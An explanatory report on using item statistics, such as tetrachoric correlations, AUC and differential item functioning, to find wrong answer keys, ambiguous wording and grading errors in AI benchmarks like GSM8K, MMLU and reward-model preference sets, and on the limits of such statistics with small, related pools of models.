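To decide whether a flagged question is faulty, someone has to check its wording and answer key, and often how the grading program handled the models' answers. Three studies have compared flags with such checks. On some benchmarks, more than four in five flagged questions were faulty, but the flagging methods also miss many faults.

### Precision, sensitivity and AUC

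Precision is the share of flagged questions that are faulty, which tells a reviewer with time for only 50 questions how much of that time will go to real faults. Someone who has to vouch for the whole benchmark also needs the sensitivity, the share of all faulty questions that were flagged. Suppose a benchmark of 1,000 questions has 80 faulty ones, and 40 of them are among the 50 flagged. The precision is 80% and the sensitivity is 50%. Fifty questions drawn at random would include about four faulty ones, so flagging finds ten times as many as chance would, but it misses the other 40.

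Both figures depend on how far down the ranking the reviewer goes, while the area under the curve (AUC) covers the whole ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty question ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than random order and 1 is perfect. If the AUC is 0.87 and the benchmark has 920 sound questions, a faulty question has on average about 120 sound ones ranked above it.

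### Expert review of nine benchmarks

Truong and colleagues took models' answers from HELM's public results, ranked the questions of nine benchmarks by mean tetrachoric correlation, and had reviewers check the 50 lowest in each.

| Benchmark | Questions | Share flagged | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 997 | 5% | A psychologist specialising in mathematics assessment |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 271 | 18% | The same psychologist |
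| AIR-Bench (AI safety) | 5,693 | 1% | One of the benchmark's authors |
| ThaiExam | 560 | 9% | A native Thai-speaking expert |
| MedQA | 998 | 5% | Two licensed medical professionals |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 252 | 20% | The same two |
| MMLU professional medicine | 261 | 19% | The same two |
| OpenBookQA (common-sense questions) | 500 | 10% | Checked against public sources such as Wikipedia |
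| MMLU, five other subjects | 565 | 9% | Checked against public sources such as Wikipedia |

The highest rate among the nine benchmarks was 84%, where the reviewers confirmed 42 of the 50 flagged questions as faulty.

Precision also isn't comparable across benchmarks. If 10% of the clinical-knowledge test's 252 questions were faulty, there would be only about 25 to find, so even a perfect ranking would reach a precision of only 50% in its top 50. With the same rate of faults, AIR-Bench would have far more than 50 faulty questions, and a perfect ranking could reach 100%. Low precision on a small benchmark may therefore mean only that the benchmark has few faulty questions.

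The experts read only flagged questions, so most of the nine benchmarks have no error rate for unflagged questions to compare with. The experts also knew that every question they read was suspected of being faulty.

### Kinds of fault

Truong and colleagues distinguish wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions and grading errors. GSM8K has all three:

- **Wrong key.** Four girls raise $750, $430, $700 and $300 for a carnival. The total is $2,180, but the key says $2,280 because its author added 400 in place of the last girl's 300.
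- **Ambiguous question.** Ezra read twice as many books as Ahmed in an hour. Ezra has read 300 and decides to read 150 more, and the question asks how many they have read altogether. The key, 675, assumes that Ahmed kept reading as well. If he stopped, the answer is 600.
- **Grading error.** Some popsicles and ice cream bars cost $7 in total. The grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although the question itself gives prices in dollars and cents.

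Many faults in the other benchmarks arose when someone copied a question from its original source. An econometrics question in MMLU refers to "question 21", which the models aren't given. In a chemistry question, a hint has become the first answer option, and the answer key now points to the wrong option. A ThaiExam question asks how many nouns a passage contains. The correct answer is seven, but the option that should be seven is three, probably because text-recognition software confused two similar Thai numerals.

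One request in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, is written in heavy slang and asks for a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur" as a character in a graphic novel. It is meant to test whether a model will produce negative stereotypes, but models that missed the slang meaning of "bird" and wrote about actual birds scored better.

Reviewers can disagree about which category a fault belongs to. In another GSM8K question, a $20,000 car loses value "at a constant rate of 21% per year" for three years. The answer key subtracts $4,200 each year and gets $7,400. Truong and colleagues call this a wrong key, since taking 21% off the remaining value each year leaves about $9,861. One could also call the wording ambiguous. The question is faulty under both descriptions, so the precision is the same.

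### The test against GSM8K-Platinum

In 2025, Joshua Vendrow and colleagues released GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of GSM8K. Truong and colleagues counted a GSM8K question as faulty if the corrected version had a different answer or left the question out. By this measure, 88 of 997 questions (8.8%) were faulty, although their paper's introduction gives an error rate of about 5%.

Ranking questions by tetrachoric correlation, scalability or item–total correlation found these 88 faulty questions much faster than two simpler rules, one of which is based on how much the models' results vary. But faulty questions soon became rarer further down each list. Even if every flag is right, a reviewer who stops after 50 questions can find at most 50 of the 88, a sensitivity of 57%.

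The psychologist who reviewed the flagged GSM8K questions found 16 faults that GSM8K-Platinum had missed, though an earlier draft of the study counted 24. If all 16 were among the 50 flagged questions, counting them raises the measured precision by 32 percentage points over GSM8K-Platinum's labels alone. Part of the gap arises because Vendrow and colleagues looked for ambiguous wording and wrong answer keys, while Truong and colleagues also counted grading errors, which come from HELM's software rather than the question.

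### A language model as first reviewer

Finding grading errors is slow for people because they have to read the models' answers as well as the question, so Truong and colleagues tried OpenAI's o1 as a first reviewer on the first 100 GSM8K questions. For each question, o1 received the answer key and several models' answers, and had to decide whether the question was valid and, if not, name the kind of fault and briefly justify the verdict. In its summary of the study, Stanford AI Lab describes this step as particularly efficient for grading errors.

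Human reviewers judged about 30 of the 100 questions faulty. The published percentages imply that 28 of these had grading errors, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong answer key. The study reports that o1 identified faulty questions with 98% precision, but a single run could not have produced that number. With 30 faulty questions, precision is 100% if there are no false alarms and at most 97% if there is one. The 98% may be an average over several runs, or the share of all 100 questions that o1 classified correctly. The study doesn't report what share of the faulty questions o1 identified. GSM8K is also easy for o1, and a model's judgment of the answer key would be much less reliable on questions it can't solve.

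The trial also affects how to interpret the expert review of GSM8K. If the first 100 questions are typical, about 28% of GSM8K questions have grading errors in HELM, so a random 50 would contain about 14. The psychologist's 16 additional faults are therefore less impressive than they seem. A precision figure that counts grading errors should be compared with a base rate of about 30%, not 8.8%.

### How much the choice of statistic matters

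Hardy and colleagues, who proposed the signed isotonic R², compared its AUC with those of older statistics on three of the same benchmarks.

| Statistic | High-school mathematics | GSM8K | MMLU, five subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed isotonic R² | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 |
| Mean φ | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 |
| Mean tetrachoric correlation | 0.765 | 0.872 | 0.866 |
| Item–rest correlation | 0.789 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
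| Scalability Z | 0.788 | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Change in alpha | 0.805 | 0.873 | 0.850 |
| 2PL discrimination | 0.711 | 0.873 | 0.837 |
| 2PL difficulty | 0.670 | 0.746 | 0.761 |

On GSM8K, the AUCs of the first seven statistics are within 0.003 of one another. With roughly 100 faulty questions among 997, an AUC of 0.87 has a standard error of about 0.02, so these differences are too small to be meaningful. Difficulty alone reaches 0.75, so reading the hardest questions first would find faulty ones much sooner than reading in random order. On the five MMLU subjects, the ordinary item–rest correlation does slightly better than the new statistic.

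The new statistic clearly outperforms the item–rest correlation only on high-school mathematics, at 0.908 against 0.789. Most of that difference comes from comparing questions in pairs, since the plain average of φ already reaches 0.889. The benchmark has only 271 questions, so a few faulty ones can change these figures considerably.

Hardy and colleagues also drew 20 smaller samples of 50 models and 200 questions from each benchmark, and ranked more than a hundred statistics by AUC. Even the best, the signed isotonic R², had an average rank of only 12.7. The next best, based on each question's tetrachoric correlations, averaged 14.0. A reviewer who already has item–rest correlations therefore has little reason to wait for a better statistic, at least on benchmarks like GSM8K.

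The test by Hardy and colleagues is not independent of the earlier one, because it reuses HELM's results and combines the fault labels of Truong and colleagues with those of Vendrow and colleagues. Some of those labels exist only because an expert read a question after it showed a low tetrachoric correlation. A faulty question with normal correlations would have gone unread and been counted as sound, which favours any statistic that resembles a correlation.

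The circularity can't be complete, though. If all the labelled faults in the five MMLU subjects were among the 50 lowest of the 565 questions on the tetrachoric measure, its AUC would be at least 0.91, but Hardy and colleagues report 0.866. They may have handled empty cells differently, or used some labels from outside the flagged 50.

### Wrong labels in preference benchmarks

Land and Bikel used different data, the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks involve comparing replies, but they also include multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH. For the reference labels, GPT-5.4 classified each item as correctly labelled, mislabelled or subjective (either reply would be an acceptable choice).

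The study's indicator, Δℓ, was positive for 874 items. Of these flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Precision falls from 93% in the first half of the list to about 69% in the second. The study's headline figure of 95% in the top 200 excludes subjective items and compares only clear errors with correct labels.

| Ranking rule | Precision in the top 200, subjective items excluded | Precision in the top 874, subjective items counted as faults |
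|---|---|---|
| Forced-ceiling Δℓ | 95.0% | 81.0% |
| How often the ten strongest models contradict the label | 91.5% | 78.6% |
| Low correlation with accuracy on the other items | 88.0% | 67.2% |
| Low 4PL ceiling | 87.0% | 73.8% |
| How often all models contradict the label | 73.5% | 66.2% |
| Low 2PL discrimination | 72.5% | 70.9% |

Here too, simply counting how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the label is only two to four percentage points behind Δℓ. The count requires no curve fitting beyond what is needed to identify those ten models.

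The 81% applies almost entirely to benchmarks that compare replies, whose items account for 842 of the 874 flags. Factual multiple-choice questions make up about a third of all the items but only 32 of the flags, which is too few to say much about precision on questions with a single correct answer.

Many of the errors come from how benchmark builders generated their labels. Hard items in RM-Bench pair a deliberately brief good reply with a detailed reply that contains an inserted mistake. Sometimes the brief reply contains so little that the flawed one is still more useful. Among the hard chat items, 32% have a positive Δℓ. In another benchmark's item about business etiquette in Japan, the supposedly better reply claims that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

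Other errors come from older benchmarks. JudgeBench takes the correct answers for its knowledge items from MMLU-Pro, and 14 of the 97 items that Land and Bikel could analyse were flagged. Mistakes in GSM8K and earlier preference datasets also reappear, sometimes in many generated variants of one question. The 874 flags therefore represent fewer than 874 separate mistakes, and correcting a source dataset does not correct the copies.

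Questions in a third group have no single best answer. In one geometry question, both replies correctly find an angle of 37 degrees, one in a short paragraph and the other in numbered steps. Such questions become more common towards the end of the list, which accounts for much of the fall in precision.

### When a language model supplies the reference labels

For each item, GPT-5.4 read arguments from up to three strong models for the benchmark's answer and from up to three for the leading alternative, then gave a verdict. If a sound item has a high Δℓ because strong models share a misconception, GPT-5.4 will read persuasive arguments for the wrong answer and may judge the item faulty, which would make the measured precision too high.

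To check part of this problem, Land and Bikel removed GPT-5.4 from the 114 models and refitted everything. Precision in the top 100 stayed at 98%, so the indicator doesn't depend on GPT-5.4's own answers, but this check can't rule out errors that GPT-5.4 shares with the other strong models. When Land and Bikel read the top flagged items, they found that GPT-5.4 identified many real errors but sometimes supported the benchmark's answer where "subjective" would have been more accurate. They did not use its verdicts for GPQA Diamond, because those questions are too specialised.

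### Faults that nobody flagged

Even when most items at the top of a list are faulty, many faults can remain further down. In Land and Bikel's data, GPT-5.4 judged 81% of the 874 flagged items to be mislabelled or subjective, which is about 708 items. It judged 3% of the 18,290 unflagged items the same way, which is about 550 more. Allowing for rounding in the 3%, between 39% and 48% of all the items it judged mislabelled or subjective had no flag.

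A short list of flagged questions is poor evidence that a benchmark is clean, as GSM8K shows. By the GSM8K-Platinum labels, 8.8% of its questions are faulty. Land and Bikel analysed 1,296 questions of the same kind in multiple-choice form. At the 8.8% rate, about 114 of them would be faulty, but only five had a positive Δℓ. The format may explain some of the difference. A model that works out the true answer and doesn't find it among the options may choose the keyed one, and an ambiguous question becomes clearer when the options fit only one reading.

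The statistics also depend on most questions being sound. In their draft, Truong and colleagues simulated 100 models and 200 questions, with discriminations spread evenly between −1 and 1, so about half the questions were reversed, meaning they favoured weaker models. Only 2PL discrimination found the reversed questions. The other statistics did about as well as chance, because when half the questions are reversed, a reversed question agrees with the rest as often as a sound one does. Real benchmarks rarely have so many reversed questions, but a single topic within one might.

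### Harder and agentic benchmarks

Most of this evidence comes from benchmarks that leading models have nearly mastered. The data accompanying Stanford AIMS Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* cover 180 models, and the highest-scoring ones date from January 2025 or earlier.

Faulty questions are easier to find on an easy benchmark. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's questions have wrong answer keys and strong models always fail these. If the models also fail 2% of the sound questions, 72% of their failures are on faulty questions. If the benchmark is hard and they fail 60% of the sound questions, the share falls to 8%. Statistics that use the whole pattern of answers work better than a count of failures, but they also work less well on a hard benchmark, because many more of its sound questions could look odd by chance.

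None of the three studies tested an agentic benchmark, in which models carry out long tasks with tools. Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* audited one, Terminal-Bench 2, by having a language model look for faults, without using response statistics. It also describes a programming benchmark whose public tests let some incorrect solutions pass. Item statistics could easily miss that fault, because success can still rise with ability. For example, if lax tests let weak models pass a task 60% of the time and strong models 95% of the time, the task would look sound.

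Evaluators could measure precision on such a benchmark by mixing flagged tasks with randomly chosen ones and giving them to experts who don't know which are which. They could also use the random tasks to estimate how many faults the flags missed.

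## How can a faulty question be told from one that measures something else?

A question that correlates poorly with the rest of a benchmark may be broken, or it may be a sound test of a different ability. Questions can be bad because of wrong answer keys, grading errors or ambiguous wording, and Hardy and colleagues add a fourth cause, which is that a question requires skills the benchmark isn't meant to measure. Their signed isotonic R² can be used to rank questions for review, but not to identify the cause.

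Statistics based only on whether each answer was marked right or wrong often can't distinguish a faulty question from one that measures something else. If strong models fail both a geometry problem with a wrong answer key and a sound COBOL problem, the two columns of the response matrix may look the same. To separate the causes, an evaluator needs information that the matrix doesn't contain, such as which wrong answers the models gave, how the grader read them and who built each model.

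### Which wrong answers the models chose

Suppose the 20 strongest models answer four multiple-choice questions, and the answer key lists A for each. The counts in this made-up table suggest different causes.

| Question | A (key) | B | C | D | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 18 | 1 | 0 | Wrong key, or a mistake the models share |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0 | Ambiguity |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | Too hard for all of them, or missing information |
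| 4 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 3 | A skill only some of them have, or contamination |

There is some evidence from MMLU-Pro for the pattern in question 1. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found 160 questions that all 37 language models in the public results got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same wrong option, and on six of these either the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley calls these cases exceptional and considers most of the keys correct. Across the 160 questions, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong option ranged from about 23%, roughly what random choice would give, to 100%. So nearly all models agreeing on an answer other than the key is a much better sign of a wrong key than every model failing the question.

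In question 2, the models split between the keyed answer and one alternative. The split may reflect two defensible readings or a misconception that half the models have, and someone has to read the question to find out which. Truong and colleagues found MMLU clinical questions that ask for rankings such as the "second most common", and these rankings vary by place and year. An evaluator can also let models flag ambiguity directly. In one of Land and Bikel's comparisons, both replies correctly conclude that a function is even, and 100 of 108 models declared a tie.

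The answers to question 3 look like guesses. If an expert can derive the keyed answer from the text alone, the question isn't missing a chart or photograph. Later models provide another check, because success should eventually rise on a question that is hard but sound, and stay low or fall on one whose answer key is wrong.

A question's estimated difficulty is a poor guide to whether it is faulty. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) compared their difficulty estimates with an independent re-annotation of 5,984 MMLU questions, which found label errors in 374. The mislabelled questions were harder on average, with a mean difficulty of 1.86 versus −0.10 for the others. But difficulties across the whole test had a standard deviation of 2.24, so many sound questions were as hard as the average mislabelled one.

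### Grading errors and answer formats

Grading errors are visible only in the models' full replies. In HELM, the grader for GSM8K takes the last number in a reply as the answer. Truong and colleagues found that this grader doesn't match "15.0" with "15" or "3 PM" with "15:00", and that it marks a model wrong for solving the problem and then repeating a number from the question. Success on such items depends partly on how a model writes its reply. An evaluator can test for this by regrading the same replies with a more tolerant program. If success then rises with ability, the question was sound and the grader caused the misfit.

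A scoring format can also imitate a second ability. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied 1,348 language models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard. Their method extends the Rasch model by placing models and items on a map:

log-odds of success = ability + easiness − distance between model and item

The same models tend to do well on items that are close together on the map. The 250 navigation questions formed two separate groups, one containing all 145 questions with the answer "No" and the other all 105 with the answer "Yes". Because the groups match the answers exactly, they are weak evidence for two skills.

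Two versions of one Mistral model scored 109 and 113 out of 250 on a task about humorous edits to names. But the first did about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the second did about 35 points better when it was C.

Questions with different answers might also differ in content, so Luo and colleagues gave 18 models the same 2,399 questions and changed only the scoring. One method compared the probabilities a model assigned to labels such as "(B)", and the other compared the probabilities of the full text of the options. Questions clustered by correct answer more strongly under label scoring. The prompts were identical, so the questions' content can't explain the difference. An evaluator who suspects a second ability can run the same test, since a real ability should still show up when the format changes.

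### When misfitting questions belong together

If a misfitting question measures a second ability, other questions that require this ability should misfit too, and they should correlate with one another. Correlation alone doesn't show a second ability, because miskeyed questions also correlate. Suppose weak models match each of two wrong keys 60% of the time and strong models 10% of the time. If half the models are weak, the two questions have a correlation of 0.27 across all models and zero among models of equal ability. Questions that share a second ability remain correlated after the analyst adjusts for general ability. Questions that share a grading bug do too, so the analyst should regrade the answers first.

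The next step is to look at the content of the questions for another skill they could plausibly measure. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, estimated separate abilities for the three kinds of request in HarmBench. The abilities for direct requests and for requests set in a longer context correlated at 0.79, but the ability for copyright requests correlated with these two at only 0.45 and 0.60. Their explanation is that a model can reproduce song lyrics only if it memorised them in training, which has little to do with its willingness to refuse.

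What a question measures can even explain why success on it falls as capability rises. WMDP tests dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and counts failure to provide it as the desired result. In Ai2's analysis, WMDP scores had a correlation of −0.89 with general reasoning. A search for wrong answer keys would flag many of these questions, although the scoring works as its designers intended.

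If an odd question is the only one of its kind, the evaluator can write several more to compare it with. If the models that solved the COBOL problem also solve new COBOL problems, the original problem measured a skill.

### Differential item functioning

A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if test takers of equal overall ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. For AI models, the groups may be model families, developers or training methods. A difference in average scores is not DIF, since one family may be better overall.

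In a made-up example, an analyst sorts 40 models from each of two families into two ability bands and counts how many pass one item.

| Ability band | Family | Pass | Fail | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | A | 12 | 18 | 40% |
| Lower | B | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Higher | A | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Higher | B | 18 | 12 | 60% |

Each family passes the item 20 times out of 40, so the totals show no difference. But family A does better in both bands, and the totals are equal only because more of its models are weak. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the bands into one odds ratio. With N models in a band,

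α = Σ (A passes × B fails / N) ÷ Σ (A fails × B passes / N)

Here α = (2.4 + 2.4) ÷ (0.9 + 0.9) = 2.67. At equal ability, the odds of success are 2.67 times as high for family A. But with only 80 models, a difference this large would arise by chance more than one time in ten.

Logistic regression does the same job without bands:

log-odds of success = α + β × ability + γ × group

The analyst tests whether γ differs from zero. In the example, using the band instead of a finer ability estimate, γ is ln 2.67, or 0.98. Both methods can miss an item that favours one family among weak models and the other among strong ones, unless the analyst adds a term that lets the gap change with ability.

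Stewart and colleagues applied both tests to HarmBench, with 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. They simulated 5,000 tables without any DIF and recorded the largest statistic in each. They flagged a HarmBench item only if its statistic exceeded 95% of those maximums. When they matched models on one overall refusal ability, Mantel–Haenszel flagged 13 of 398 items. When they matched models separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests, it flagged only one.

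A test that mixes several abilities can produce this result even if no question is faulty. Suppose one developer's models refuse more direct requests but also reproduce more lyrics. Those models would then differ on both kinds of request from other models with the same total score. Stewart and colleagues don't consider this explanation proven, because the narrower ability estimates come from the same items, so matching on them can hide real differences between developers. Some differences also seem to remain after the narrower matching, since 50 of the 398 items exceeded a looser cutoff that about 20 (5%) should exceed if all were sound.

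The same study compared 48 closed models with 33 openly available ones. The closed models passed 78% of items and the open ones 51%, but the strict test for DIF flagged no items.

On MMLU, Paquin and Jain compared other model families with Llama and found more than negligible DIF in 43% of items for Mixtral, 45% for Solar and 30% for Yi. Wrong answer keys can't explain most of this, since the re-annotation found label errors in only about 6% of questions. A DIF test can also miss a wrong key that affects all families equally.

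Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for DIF among five model families on five benchmarks, after adjusting for many abilities at once. They split the models into two halves by the account that had published them and analysed each half separately. Of the fifth of items with the most DIF in one half, 32–39% were also in the top fifth in the other, compared with the 20% expected by chance, so the differences are partly repeatable. But when two language models compared 250 such items with matched controls, without knowing which were which, they found no type of content that reliably distinguished the two groups.

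These differences can change which of two closely scored models ranks higher. Zheng and Yang rescored the models on the half of the items with the least DIF. On four of the five benchmarks, this reversed the order of 31–47% of the pairs of models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other. Rescoring on random halves of the same composition typically reversed 11–25%. They warn that low-DIF items are not necessarily a better test and that their results don't justify removing the other items.

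Research on school tests supports this caution. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) analysed 42,180 English and mathematics questions and found that many words associated with DIF belonged to minor topics the test designers had included on purpose.

Evaluators can also treat translations of a test as groups. According to *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), an average of 48% of the items in MGSM, a multilingual set of school arithmetic problems, differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions after adjustment for overall differences between languages. Either a mistranslation or wording that is naturally harder in one language could cause such a difference, so someone who reads both languages has to compare the versions to tell which.

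### Contamination and the reward-model anomaly

A benchmark question is contaminated if it was in a model's training data. When only some models have seen the question, success depends partly on exposure, so a weak model may pass a question that stronger ones fail. To test for this, the evaluator can change the names and numbers but keep the method the same. A model that memorised the answer should do worse on the new version, while one that solved the problem should do about as well as before.

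Questions with wrong answer keys offer another test, because a model that reasons correctly has little reason to choose the answer marked correct. Land and Bikel applied this test to reward models, which score replies so that developers can train other models to write better ones. When the benchmark's preferred reply appeared to be the wrong one, most reward models agreed with the benchmark 38% of the time. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed 78% of the time, but it did not stand out in this way on factual multiple-choice questions.

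Land and Bikel consider two explanations. The model's training data included 40 million pairs of replies from public collections, and some of the benchmark's pairs may have been among them. Or its developers may have over-optimised for the benchmark, for example by generating training data that resembled it or by keeping whichever version scored best. Both explanations predict the same answers, so we can't tell them apart from the response matrix. The developers released the training data for an earlier generation of the model but not for V2, so outside researchers can't search V2's data for the benchmark's questions. The model may also have learned a similar labelling habit from unrelated data.

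Testing the model on new comparisons, built by the same flawed rules after its release, would help show why it agrees with the wrong labels. If it still agreed with them, memory of particular pairs could not be the reason. If it stopped agreeing, it might have memorised the old pairs, or its developers might have selected a version that happened to fit them.

### When strong models share a mistake

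Strong models tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement on an answer is not good evidence that the answer key is wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined cases in which two models both missed a four-option question. If they had picked among the three wrong options at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. They agreed substantially more often, and two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Some of these shared errors may be correct answers to questions with wrong keys, which would raise agreement especially among accurate models.

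Consistent answers from a model don't show that a question is sound either. Bradley gave GPT-4o nine reading questions without the passages they referred to, 1,200 times each. On three of them, it chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time.

The six GPQA Diamond questions that Land and Bikel's method flagged may be cases of this kind. Two independent experts had to answer each question correctly before it entered the benchmark. One question concerns an imaginary molecule with many possible forms and asks what researchers should do before simulating how it binds to a protein. The keyed answer is to use laboratory binding tests alongside computer predictions. The models' most common other answer is to analyse all the forms and prioritise those most likely to be active. That sounds reasonable, which may be why strong models choose it.

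When strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the chance that the key is wrong therefore depends on the benchmark. Suppose the models agree on such an answer for 80% of questions with wrong keys. On an easy benchmark where 5% of keys are wrong and the models share a mistake on 1% of sound questions, the chance is 81%. On a hard, carefully checked benchmark where 1% of keys are wrong and the models share a mistake on 5% of sound questions, it is 14%.

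### A review procedure

Land and Bikel describe their flagged items as a queue for review rather than a set of corrections. A reviewer could work through such a queue in this order:

1. Collect the full replies of about ten models from different developers, including strong and weak ones, and check that the grader read each answer correctly.
2. Count which answers the strongest models chose, and note whether they agree, split or scatter.
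3. Look for other items that remain correlated with this one at equal ability, and check whether they share a topic, a correct answer, a format or a source.
4. Test for DIF between families. If only some models do unexpectedly well, try a reworded version of the question.
5. Give the question to a person who knows the subject, without the key or the models' answers. After answering it, this person reads the key and a sample of replies, including some that the grader accepted and some that it rejected.

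The reviewer should work out the problem before reading an argument for any answer, because a fluent argument for a wrong answer can persuade someone who hasn't. The reviewer should also run any calculation or program, since the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The reviewer then records the cause, or "undecided" if the evidence doesn't settle it. For the COBOL problem, the reviewer might record that the answer key is correct, the grader worked, and the models that failed the problem also failed three new COBOL problems.

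## Are there enough distinct models to trust these statistics?

Psychometricians developed item statistics for tests with far more test takers than questions, whereas benchmarks usually have far more questions than models. Truong and colleagues say human tests usually have thousands to tens of thousands of test takers, and *Multidimensional Item Response Theory under General Latent Distributions* (2026) simulates 2,000 people answering 20 or 50 questions. But only 40 to 91 models took each of the nine benchmarks that Truong and colleagues reviewed.

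The imbalance harms item statistics more than model scores. In the simulations in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, the error in a model's estimated ability shrinks with the square root of the number of items, while the error in an item's estimated difficulty or discrimination shrinks with the square root of the number of models. A benchmark with 5,000 items and 40 models may therefore rank the models precisely but give little information about any single item. Halving the error in an item's discrimination requires four times as many models, and adding more items barely reduces it.

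### How uncertain one correlation is

Suppose an item has an item–rest correlation of r = 0.2 among N models. A standard approximation gives the 95% confidence interval as

tanh(artanh(r) ± 1.96 / √(N − 3))

The last column of the table shows how many of 1,000 sound items would have a negative measured correlation by chance if each had a true correlation of 0.2.

| Independent models | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.2 | Sound items with a negative correlation, out of 1,000 |
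|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.08 to 0.45 | 82 |
| 100 | 0.00 to 0.38 | 23 |
| 200 | 0.06 to 0.33 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 0.16 to 0.24 | 0 |

With 50 models, an item with an observed correlation of 0.2 with the rest of the test could be unrelated to it or could fit well. A reviewer who checked every item with a negative correlation would read about 82 sound items along with the faulty ones.

Small pools of models are better at revealing gross faults than subtle ones. If an item's correlation is −0.5, the interval with 50 models runs from −0.68 to −0.26, entirely below zero. This helps to explain how expert reviewers could confirm up to 84% of the flags on a benchmark with results from fewer than 100 models. They read only the 50 lowest items, where the evidence was strongest.

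### When the estimation fails

Jiang and colleagues studied how well IRT works with small pools of AI models. They took item parameters and capability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, simulated response matrices under three common IRT models, and compared four estimation methods. Marginal maximum likelihood averages over an assumed distribution of capabilities. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of parameter values, while variational inference uses a faster approximation instead. A pseudo-Siamese estimator uses paired neural networks.

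Across 18,000 simulated conditions, the classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The tools that scaled could produce unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few AI models or their capabilities were not normally distributed. An evaluator with a large benchmark and few models may therefore have only the less reliable tools available. The simulated answers also followed the IRT models exactly, which real answers may not.

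The shape of the capability distribution matters because an item's curve can be estimated only at abilities where there are models. If a pool has weak models with abilities near −1 and strong ones near +1, their answers show the item's success rate only near those two points, and many 4PL curves with different floors, ceilings and slopes pass through both.

Tests on real data have run into similar trouble. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) used 2,211 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. A standard program, mirt, failed to converge on four of the six benchmarks, including GPQA, which has only 1,192 items. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ill-conditioned data, which can arise when nearly all models give the same result on an item. They left py-irt, a program based on variational inference, out of the real-data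 comparison because it was much less accurate in their simulations. Their own method ran 41 to 86 times as fast as the fastest alternative, but it allows only non-negative discriminations, so it can't identify reversed items.

With very few models, some estimates can be unstable even when the fit succeeds. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) fitted a 2PL to the answers of 29 models on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic benchmark. The estimated abilities ranked the models much as raw accuracy did (rank correlation 0.857). But one version of GPT-4o had an estimated ability of about −1.8 with a wide confidence interval, interpreted in the study as a sign of unstable estimation.

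Models bunched at the top of the scale cause a related problem. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of harmful requests, 67 of 77 models have safety scores above 0.95. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* reports that IRT still spreads these 67 over abilities from 1.19 to 6.06. But each fails fewer than one request in twenty, so the differences rest on few failures. For a model with no failures, maximum likelihood has no finite ability estimate, so any number reported for it depends on the prior or on limits in the software.

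### Related models are not independent respondents

The intervals above assume that each model is a separate case. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy and colleagues report that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are variants of a few base models. These variants include fine-tunes (models given further training), merges (combinations of several models' parameters) and quantizations (versions stored at lower numerical precision). Counting each as a new respondent makes the estimates look more precise than they are and biases the apparent structure towards the largest families of related models.

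Hardy and colleagues also found that about 9% of the variation in leaderboard scores was associated with who contributed each entry, a larger share than for either the model's architecture or its type of tuning. They caution that the contributor label also reflects unrecorded differences in training and documentation, so the 9% does not measure the effect of particular people.

On agentic benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, each row is a model combined with a scaffold, so two rows may share a model or a scaffold.

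Paquin and Jain counted the relatives in their MMLU data. Their 1,000 leaderboard models reduce to 869 distinct checkpoints (saved versions of a model) and only 50 combinations of base family and size. If the 1,000 models formed 50 equal groups of m = 20, and two members of a group had results on an item that correlated at ρ, the effective number of models for estimating the item's success rate would be

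N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

| Correlation within groups | Effective number of models |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 208 |
| 0.5 | 95 |
| 0.8 | 62 |

Paquin and Jain consider the redundancy harmless for their item parameters. They estimated difficulty separately from two random halves of 500 models, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.992. However, random halves contain the same families in roughly the same proportions, so the result shows that another sample from this leaderboard would give nearly the same difficulties, but not that models from a new family would. When they compared families, they found more than negligible DIF in 30–45% of items, so a pool with a different mix of families could produce different estimates. The correlation also covers only difficulty, whereas a search for misfitting items relies mainly on discrimination.

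Splitting the pool by family or developer would be a harder test. An evaluator can also leave out one developer's models at a time and recalculate the item statistics. If an item is no longer flagged without those models, the flag may only reflect how they tend to answer.

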